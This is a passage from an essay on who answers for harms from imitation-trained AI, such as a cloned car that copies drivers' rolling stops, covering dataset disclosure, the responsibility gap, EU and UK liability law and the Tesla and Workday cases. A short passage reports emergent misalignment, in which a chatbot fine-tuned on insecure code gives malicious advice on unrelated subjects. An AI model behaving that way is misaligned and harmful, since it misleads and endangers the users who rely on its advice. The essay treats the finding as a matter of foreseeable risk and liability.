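The testing report matters most here. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent" and having testers look for harms that its creators did not foresee. In this example, the dataset would fail the test, and its publisher would have to collect better recordings or state plainly that the dataset is unsuitable for teaching cars to stop.

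Hutchinson and colleagues describe accountability as a process in which somebody gives information, others question it, and consequences follow. Their proposal covers only the information and leaves out liability. They also warn against using data as a scapegoat. Blaming biased data explains little if nobody recorded who chose the data and why.

A court that followed the *Winter* decision might object that disclosure is the kind of warning the *Winter* court refused to require, because a publisher would have to investigate before it could warn. But a dataset is easier to check than a mushroom guide, which requires an expert on mushrooms. A publisher can have a program count the cars that crossed the line without stopping, or have a person watch a random sample. The duty could also be limited to facts that the publisher knows or can easily find out.

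Voluntary disclosure has not achieved much. Hutchinson and colleagues observed that data work earns little recognition, so few people have a reason to document it well. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists how data were labelled, and by whom, as part of the information needed to judge a model, but notes that companies protect trade secrets and that no standard requirements exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the origins of most large training collections are still thinly documented. Lawsuits may change this. Leshchenko's *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation* (2026) reports that plaintiffs increasingly focus on where the data came from and what records exist to prove it.

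Disclosure does not pay the cyclist's hospital bills, but it can help her show who was at fault. If the publisher hid the 70 rolling stops, she has evidence against it. If the testing report included them and the designer trained on the recordings anyway, the designer cannot claim ignorance.

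## Whether designers should answer

A designer who reads a dataset's testing report learns how the demonstrators behaved, but not necessarily how a machine trained on their demonstrations will behave. The best-known argument for excusing designers is that nobody can know this in advance.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. His argument has five steps:

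1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes how it will behave. The operator is therefore responsible for what the machine does when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, in response to people and places its manufacturer has never seen. If it uses a neural network, nobody can read what it has learned, and tests give only indirect evidence.
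4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent a particular harmful act.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but could not have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

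Matthias thinks society cannot realistically do without learning machines, so morality and the law will have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. In a footnote he considers designers who can predict a machine's behaviour statistically. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that no errors will occur, so it does not help to settle who is responsible when one does.

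### Choosing to release the machine

A designer who cannot control what a machine does next still decides whether to release it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, compares this decision to that of a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure but drives anyway. She has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she is responsible because she knowingly took the risk. To be responsible on this view, a person must have caused the harm, decided for herself, and known, or had a duty to know, what might follow. She need not have controlled the event itself, so the first step of Matthias's argument is too strict.

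The law has long treated the owners of dangerous things in a similar way. A tiger's keeper cannot predict when it will attack, but in many countries must pay for the injuries even if the cage was sound. A keeper who took every reasonable precaution may still deserve no blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to managers. They consider a car company manager culpable for the consequences of putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the developers, who usually have less say over the release.

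Unpredictability alone cannot be enough for blame, however, because then every company that released a learning machine would be at fault, including one whose cars halved the number of road deaths. *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024) considers whether simply exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot could count as criminal negligence. That might be reasonable when such robots first come onto the market, but for the long run the paper favours strict licensing and compensation without proof of fault. Blaming a designer fairly requires identifying a kind of harm that the designer could have foreseen and a precaution that the designer could have taken.

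The handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that there is no gap even then, because holding someone responsible is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. People can change whom they question and what they expect of them, but if they always find somebody to blame, they may sometimes blame a person who doesn't deserve it, which is the injustice that worried Matthias.

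In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further than Tigard and finds too many responsible people rather than none. Kiener uses "responsible" in a weaker sense than blame. A person is *answerable* for a harm, and owes the victim an explanation, if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. It would be callous of him to call it an accident and drive on, and the parents can rightly expect him to explain what happened and show that he had taken care. If an autonomous lorry kills the child, the people who may be answerable include the software engineers and the staff who tested it. On this account, the family has people to question, but Kiener does not settle which of them, if any, the family may resent.

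### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four separate problems:

| Gap | What is missing | At the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone involved in the collision has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to one another | The engineers cannot say why the car rolled |
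| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | The agency that approved the car relied on a company's secret tests |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | Nobody at the company thinks it is their job to ask whether the drivers obeyed the law |

Imitation learning makes the last gap especially likely. An engineer whose task is to raise agreement with the recordings can do it very well without asking whether the people in them should be copied. Franglen's program at St George's agreed closely with the selection panel, and for years hardly anyone at the school asked whether the panel was fair.

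The four gaps need different remedies. A law that makes the company pay without proof of fault helps the cyclist, but a rich company may treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Better tools for explaining a network's decisions may come too late to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose conditions for the whole arrangement of people and machines. One, *tracing*, requires that for every relevant action of the system, at least one person in the chain understands what the system can and cannot do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

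A company can meet part of that condition by naming the people responsible before the release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar commitment. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that this management works. They must also give the people assigned enough money, staff, information and computing power. The commitment concerns systemic risks from general-purpose models, so it does not cover a car maker's driving policy, but the same arrangement would work there. Naming people this way would also make it harder for a company to spread a decision over a committee of 21 until no member feels responsible.

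### Which faults a designer can predict

The technical evidence mostly affects the third and fourth steps of Matthias's argument. The lift and robot dog in his examples keep learning while people use them. A cloned driving policy usually stops learning before release and stays fixed until the next update, so the designer can test exactly the policy that customers will use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was closer to Matthias's examples because it kept learning from strangers after release.

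Faults that many demonstrators share are the easiest to predict. If 70 of 100 recorded drivers roll through the stop sign, a cloned car will roll through it about 70 per cent of the time, and a designer can predict this before training by counting those drivers. The designer cannot know which of those rolls will injure a cyclist, but a drunk driver is responsible even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. Matthias's remark about statistics applies to a lift that runs close to its best performance and still fails now and then, not to a car whose most probable action is the fault.

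Designers can predict that errors will arise during learning, but not exactly which ones. Since Ross and Bagnell published their bound in 2010, designers have had good reason to look for these errors by letting the policy act before release. The rarer the fault, the more testing they need to find it. A car that rolls on 70 per cent of approaches has about a 0.2 per cent chance (0.3⁵) of passing five test approaches in a row. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 approaches, the designer would need about 3,000 approaches to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Missing the common fault is therefore much harder to excuse than missing the rare one.

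Emergent misalignment comes closest to a real gap in responsibility. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code in 2024 could have expected it to write insecure code, but had little reason to expect malicious advice on other subjects. Betley and colleagues first described that effect in February 2025. A designer who trains on similar data today and tests only the chatbot's programming is taking a documented risk.

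Designers who use inverse reinforcement learning know that they cannot separate a person's goals from her biases using recordings alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved it. A designer who assumes that the 70 drivers were acting on their real preferences has therefore made a choice and cannot blame the data for it.

### Five decisions that belong to the designer

Unlike the recorded drivers, the designer made at least five decisions that affected every car.

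| Decision | What the designer could have done | Effect on the car | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Train only on the 30 full stops | Stops at this sign | Fewer recordings, so the car may cope badly with unusual approaches |
| Training objective | Add a penalty for rolling | Rolls less often | Rolling never disappears completely |
| Output rule | Override the policy at every stop sign the car detects | Stops whatever the drivers did | Drives past the sign hidden by the hedge |
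| Model of the demonstrator | Assume that haste makes rolling more tempting by 1.5 | Stops | The same correction may cause dangerous braking at amber lights |
| Tests | Judge the car by the traffic code instead of by more drivers | The designer learns of the fault before the release | Misses faults that nobody thinks to look for |

The penalty in the second row shows how these decisions interact. If the designer adds λ*q* to the cloning loss, where *q* is the probability of rolling, the quantity to minimise becomes

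$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q) + \lambda q$$

Its slope is zero when λ = 0.7/*q* − 0.3/(1 − *q*). A penalty of 0.8 lowers the rate of rolling from 70 to 50 per cent, a penalty of 6.7 lowers it to 10 per cent, and a penalty of about 70 lowers it to 1 per cent. But if the car is set to always take its most probable action, a penalty slightly above 0.8 is enough to make it stop every time. With that setting and no penalty, the car rolls every time, so a designer who adjusts one setting without checking the others can easily make the fault worse.

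Designers also inherit faults from tools other people built. Ulgen, in *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, describes working on technical standards in 2018 and finding that WordNet, a database of word meanings, listed "the white man's burden" as a kind of obligation. The phrase comes from an 1899 poem by Kipling that urged the United States to take colonial control of the Philippines. Designers who use WordNet in a chatbot today didn't choose that entry, but they can search the database for others like it, which the chatbot's users can't do. Ulgen therefore wants duties that apply from the first design onwards, as well as sanctions after something goes wrong.

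### The defence that the machine is no worse than people

A designer might admit all this and reply that the car just drives as people do. If 70 per cent of drivers roll through the stop sign and the car does so 70 per cent of the time, replacing the drivers with cars does not make anyone less safe.

The reply would not have helped St George's, whose program was also no more biased than the people it copied. Common practice is not a complete defence in negligence law either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most other tug owners did not supply radios. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, courts in medical negligence cases have also become less willing to let professional opinion alone decide what counts as reasonable care.

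Averages can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and a fleet of autonomous cars would injure 30 occupants and 40 cyclists. The total falls from 100 to 70, but the risk to cyclists doubles. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that some accidents will be nobody's fault, as when a properly built bridge collapses, but only if the technology lowers the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as possible. This fleet would fail the second condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that even this standard leaves too much to engineers, who would decide what is technically feasible.

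Another difference is that every car in a fleet runs the same policy. Suppose 1,000 people drive past a sign each day, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing it. About 10 miss it on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 identical cars replace them, and the angle of the sun makes all of them miss the sign on one day in 100 and none on the other 99. The average is still 10 a day, but a town can prepare for about 10 mistakes every day more easily than for 1,000 on a single day.

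Repetition also makes a fault easier to correct. Tesla removed its rolling-stop feature with a software update, but there is no equivalent way to make 70 human drivers stop. Designers can therefore reasonably be expected to do more than individual drivers. They learn about every car with the same software from the first credible report of a fault, whereas only the driver involved learns from a near miss. If the company leaves the fault in place for another year, it cannot excuse itself by comparing its cars with human drivers.

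The defence is stronger when the question is whether to release the car at all. If the car would prevent many deaths, more people would die while it was kept off the road until it was perfect, and a designer who releases it with some unavoidable faults may deserve praise. But the rolling stop is easy to avoid, so for that fault the relevant comparison is with a car that stops fully, which the designer could have built.

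### Product liability in the European Union

An injured cyclist may not need to establish whether the designer deserves blame. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, but a substantial software update can make an old product count as new.

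Under the directive, a product, including AI software, is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's robot dog would therefore struggle to escape liability by arguing that the dog taught itself to gallop.

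ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money they lose. The directive also covers damage to private property and data, but not discrimination alone. An applicant rejected by a program like the one at St George's would have to rely on equality law.

Proving a defect in a neural network can be difficult, so the directive eases the burden of proof in two ways. If the cyclist presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. EUbusiness reports that if proof is still excessively difficult, the court may require her to show only that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused her injury. The manufacturer can then contest that finding. She does not have to find out which recordings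 led the car to roll, or whether it copied the fault at all, so the unreliability of attribution methods matters much less here than in a claim against a driver.

One of a manufacturer's defences resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what was known in the world, not what the company's engineers had read. If the company keeps control of the product through updates, the relevant period extends beyond the day of sale. Member states may exclude this defence.

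The defence would be useless for the rolling stop, which anyone could discover by counting recordings or watching the car. It might have protected a company whose chatbot became broadly misaligned in 2024, but the directive covers only products released after 9 December 2026, well after researchers described the effect. The defence will matter mostly for unexpected behaviour that nobody has yet described in published work.

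It is less clear how courts will handle the defence that a car drives no worse than people do. The directive does not specify whether people are entitled to expect a car to drive as safely as an average driver, a careful driver or the best comparable system. A car that breaks the traffic code most of the time would probably fail every standard except that of the average driver.

### Claims that the directive leaves out

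The directive does not cover harm caused by a system that is still being tested and is not yet on the market. Victims have to use national law, which generally means proving that somebody was at fault. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about who is responsible in such cases.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for a new European approach with Jahangir. *Von der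 Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers remain divided. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," rejecting the idea that AI deserves special leniency as an innovation.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on designers before anyone gets hurt. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. Designers must document where the data came from, how people labelled them and what the designers assumed the data measure. They must also look for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, and take steps against them.

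These requirements can conflict in imitation learning. The recordings of the 100 drivers may be representative of how people drive, and they contain no errors if the sensors worked. They are unsuitable only because the purpose is to drive lawfully. A designer who checks whether the data is accurate, but not whether it suits that purpose, could easily think that 70 rolling stops are fine.

Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU rules. It would apply to a modern version of the St George's program, because the AI Act classes admission to education as a high-risk use. The school's application forms did not ask about race, which would have made it hard to look for bias as the article requires. Under strict conditions, the Act allows designers to use sensitive information such as race to detect and correct bias.

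These duties have not taken effect yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the group of uses that includes admissions. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is in August 2028. The regulation did not change the data governance duty itself.

The delay may also affect claims for compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question. Even where Article 10 counts as such a requirement, a claimant cannot rely on a breach of it until the duty applies. A designer who ignores faults in a dataset before then may still be negligent under ordinary national law.

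### California's AB 316

California has legislated against Matthias's conclusion more directly. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the cyclist sues there, the car company cannot use the defense that the car made its own decision.

Under AB 316, the cyclist still has to prove her case. The company can't argue that the machine acted on its own, but it can still dispute that the car caused her injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to the fault of others. A company that trained its car on 70 rolling stops would have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, but the argument would be much stronger for one whose chatbot turned malicious in 2024 after training on insecure code.

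## Whether deployers and users should answer

A taxi company that buys the car trained on the 100 drivers can keep it away from the crossing with the hedge, pay somebody to watch it, check its logs, and take it off the road after a near miss, even though the company cannot change what the car learned. The company can stop using the car the same day, while the designer may need months to gather new recordings and retrain the policy.

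Deployers differ in how easily they can detect a fault. Suppose the car misses a stop sign once in 1,000 approaches. A company whose 50 taxis each pass 40 signs a day will have about two misses a day, and should find the fault within a week if it checks its logs. A private owner who passes three signs a day will see a miss about once a year. However, an owner supervising from the driver's seat can brake when it happens, which the company's managers can't. A user who trains a machine with her own demonstrations is a data source as well as a deployer, and knows what she showed it.

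### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down shortly before the impact, and news coverage soon focused on her. The local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's built-in safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving. With those features on, the car would probably have braked in time. Prosecutors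 never charged Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

One can reply that Uber's failures do not excuse the safety driver's. She had accepted a job that consisted of watching the road, and people crossing it depended on her to do so. Elish agrees that operators make mistakes, and that those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made its 1979 accident worse. But she objects to explanations that blame the operator and leave out the people who designed and managed the system.

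How much blame a supervisor deserves therefore depends on whether she could have done what she undertook to do. Suppose a car approaches the stop sign at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. Comfortable braking, at 3 m/s², takes 32 metres, and hard braking, at 7 m/s², takes 14. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car brakes normally has the 18 metres in between, or 1.3 seconds, to notice that it hasn't and press the pedal herself. Many surprised drivers need longer than that. She could brake earlier at every sign, but then she might as well drive the car herself.

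Supervision also gets harder as the machine improves. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, and that their skills fade. A supervisor who has watched a car stop correctly 999 times will find it hard to concentrate on the next approach. A company that relies on supervisors can reduce the problem with shorter shifts or a camera that checks where they are looking. If it does neither, it shares responsibility for their inattention.

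Rules can create a crumple zone too. According to Elish, an autopilot in American aviation counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, officially only the pilot has malfunctioned.

Elish's evidence about blame comes mainly from press coverage and accident reports. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever one made an error, but when both did, they blamed the machine less, as Elish would predict. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, however, Liu and Du (2022) found that people tended to blame the automation more than the human. The result may depend on how researchers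 describe the crash. Neither study covered the people whose recordings trained the car, so neither shows how the public would divide blame among demonstrators, maker and user.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide the fault for a fatal crash between a supervising driver and the car's maker. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

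According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. The plaintiffs' lawyer, quoted by Electrek (2026), also blamed Tesla for misrepresenting what Autopilot could do. Imitation was not the deciding issue, and the jury did not have to consider what recordings the software had learned from.

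The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee, which left 33 per cent for Tesla. Tesla's bill still came to about 243 million dollars:

| Part of the award against Tesla | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | 19.5 |
| Compensation to Angulo | 23.1 |
| Punitive damages | 200.0 |

The jury held the driver, McGee, twice as responsible as Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and the award includes only Tesla's third of the total compensation. Most of the award is punitive damages, so its size is a poor guide to how the jury divided the fault.

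Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and reports that the Chamber has asked the court to throw out the whole verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that Tesla repeatedly warned drivers to pay attention, that McGee ignored the warnings, and that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct comparable to manslaughter. The plaintiffs relied only on strict liability, so the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral fault.

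If the foundation's argument succeeds, the punitive damages could disappear or fall to the amount of the compensation, but Tesla's share of the fault would stay at 33 per cent. A court can accept that McGee failed in his duty and still hold Tesla responsible for making that failure more likely.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of this question in advance. A company that wants the law to treat its car as self-driving must obtain authorisation and accept responsibility for how the car drives. While the authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the *user-in-charge*, is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the driving. If the car rolls through a stop sign, regulators can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or withdraw the authorisation.

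The user-in-charge keeps the duties she can carry out, such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive. She must also take over if the car signals her to and she has enough time to respond. If she ignores the signal, she becomes answerable for the driving when the time runs out. This avoids the 1.3-second problem, because the car has to warn her and she doesn't have to notice its mistake herself. For cars that carry passengers with nobody in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journeys, so a taxi company could not leave everything to the designer.

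The act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which also affects the defence that a car drives no worse than people do. A car that copies 70 rolling stops from 100 ordinary motorists could match the average driver and still fall short of that standard.

A separate 2018 law covers compensation. Under it, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An owner who knowingly skips a safety-critical software update can lose cover for her own injuries or have to repay the insurer.

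None of this protects the driver of a car that needs constant supervision, such as one using Tesla's FSD (Supervised), because she is still legally driving. The act does make it an offence to market such a car in a way likely to make people think it can safely drive itself. Most of the system is not yet in force. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

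### Mobley v. Workday

An employer that buys hiring software has more time to think than a driver, but often knows less about the system than the company that made it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

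His complaint alleged that the software reflected employers' biases and relied on biased training data. If so, it would be a much larger version of the St George's program, which copied its selectors' discrimination. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

American discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin (2024) ruled that a software vendor can be such an agent if employers have given it a job they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The employers remain liable even when they delegate the job.

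Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who used it without knowing this would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. But if an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove all applicants over 40, only the employer answers for the decision, because the spreadsheet's maker took no part in it.

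At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose but allowed those about *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, even unintentionally. This matters for imitation learning because a cloned policy can discriminate without anyone intending it.

In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) supports the ruling and proposes a way to decide less clear cases. A vendor is an agent if recruiters almost always follow its software's recommendations, even though they are free to overrule them, but not if they treat a recommendation as one consideration among several. An employer that downloads a published model and runs it without the publisher's involvement answers alone, because it has delegated nothing to the publisher.

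A recruiter who approves whatever the software recommends can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a system's errors despite having little control over them. If she has 500 applications to review in an hour, she has about seven seconds for each, and the employer that set that pace has in effect left the decisions to the software.

In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law go ahead. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that Workday would be directly liable for its own part in the hiring decisions, so its liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

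The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step was low. More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want.

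According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues mainly that employers control the process, since each one switches on the features, configures them and decides whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If this comparison is sound, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections, though similar outcomes in the plaintiffs' own cases could still hide a difference between groups of applicants. If Workday wins at the hearing on 9 March 2027, it will be harder for applicants to sue together, but that would not in itself undo the ruling that a vendor can be an agent.

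Employers may struggle to find out whether such software is biased. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. An employer can ask for test results before it signs a contract. It can also test the software the way Collier tested the St George's program, by changing only an applicant's apparent race or sex.

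### Users who teach their own machines

Suppose a car learns its owner's commute by recording her for a month, and she rolls through the same stop sign every morning. The car will roll through it too. Unlike the 100 drivers, she knows that a machine is copying her, knows where it will drive, and decides when to switch it on. She therefore has none of an unwitting demonstrator's excuses. If the car hits a cyclist while rolling through that sign, she is to blame both as its teacher and as its deployer.

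The designer is still answerable, because it could have programmed the car to stop at every sign it detects, whatever the owner did. A company that releases a machine for untrained people to teach should expect some of them to teach it badly, as Microsoft should have with Tay.

The owner has a much better excuse for errors that arise during learning. Few owners have heard of compounding error, so she could hardly have predicted what the car would do after braking late. The designer knows about the problem and can ask her for more varied demonstrations or make the car hand back control in situations unlike any she recorded.

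Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, would describe the designer's failure here as one of testing and teaching. They argue that nobody can fully control such systems, but that developers and sellers have a great deal of control over how thoroughly they test the systems and how clearly they explain the systems' limits. They prefer specific warnings to broad disclaimers, which leave the user with a large risk and no guidance. For example, an owner who is warned that the car has never practised this crossing in rain knows when to take over, unlike one who is warned only that it may behave unpredictably.

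### What makes a deployer more responsible

A deployer's responsibility rises once it knows about a fault. If the car rolls through stop signs on 70 per cent of approaches, its owner has a 91 per cent chance of seeing this at least once in the first two approaches. Once she has seen it, she cannot claim the next roll surprised her. The taxi company may know earlier, if the dataset's testing report showed that 70 of 100 drivers did not stop. It would then need a reason to send the car out without a remedy such as a route that avoids stop signs.

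Using a system outside the conditions of its demonstrations also counts against a deployer, but only if the deployer could have known those conditions. If the designer says that all the recordings come from dry roads, a company that sends its taxis out in snow is responsible for that risk. Smart and colleagues give a contrasting example from South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor in 2015. Sleeping on a floor mat is common there, but the designers may not have thought of it. The woman was using her home normally, so the designers were responsible for the omission.

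Ignoring incidents is the hardest failure to excuse. St George's kept using its program for about two years after an administrator raised concerns. If a taxi company's cars miss two stop signs a day, putting off the investigation for a week allows another 14 misses. Each day the company decides again to keep the cars running, with more evidence than it had the day before.

The EU's AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, including hiring software. They must follow the designer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it has become dangerous, they must suspend it and inform the designer and the authorities. These duties are among those postponed to December 2027.

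The designer also has to report misses to deployers. A small taxi company may never have had a miss at the hedge crossing, so it will not know to route its cars around the crossing until the designer passes on what other companies have found.
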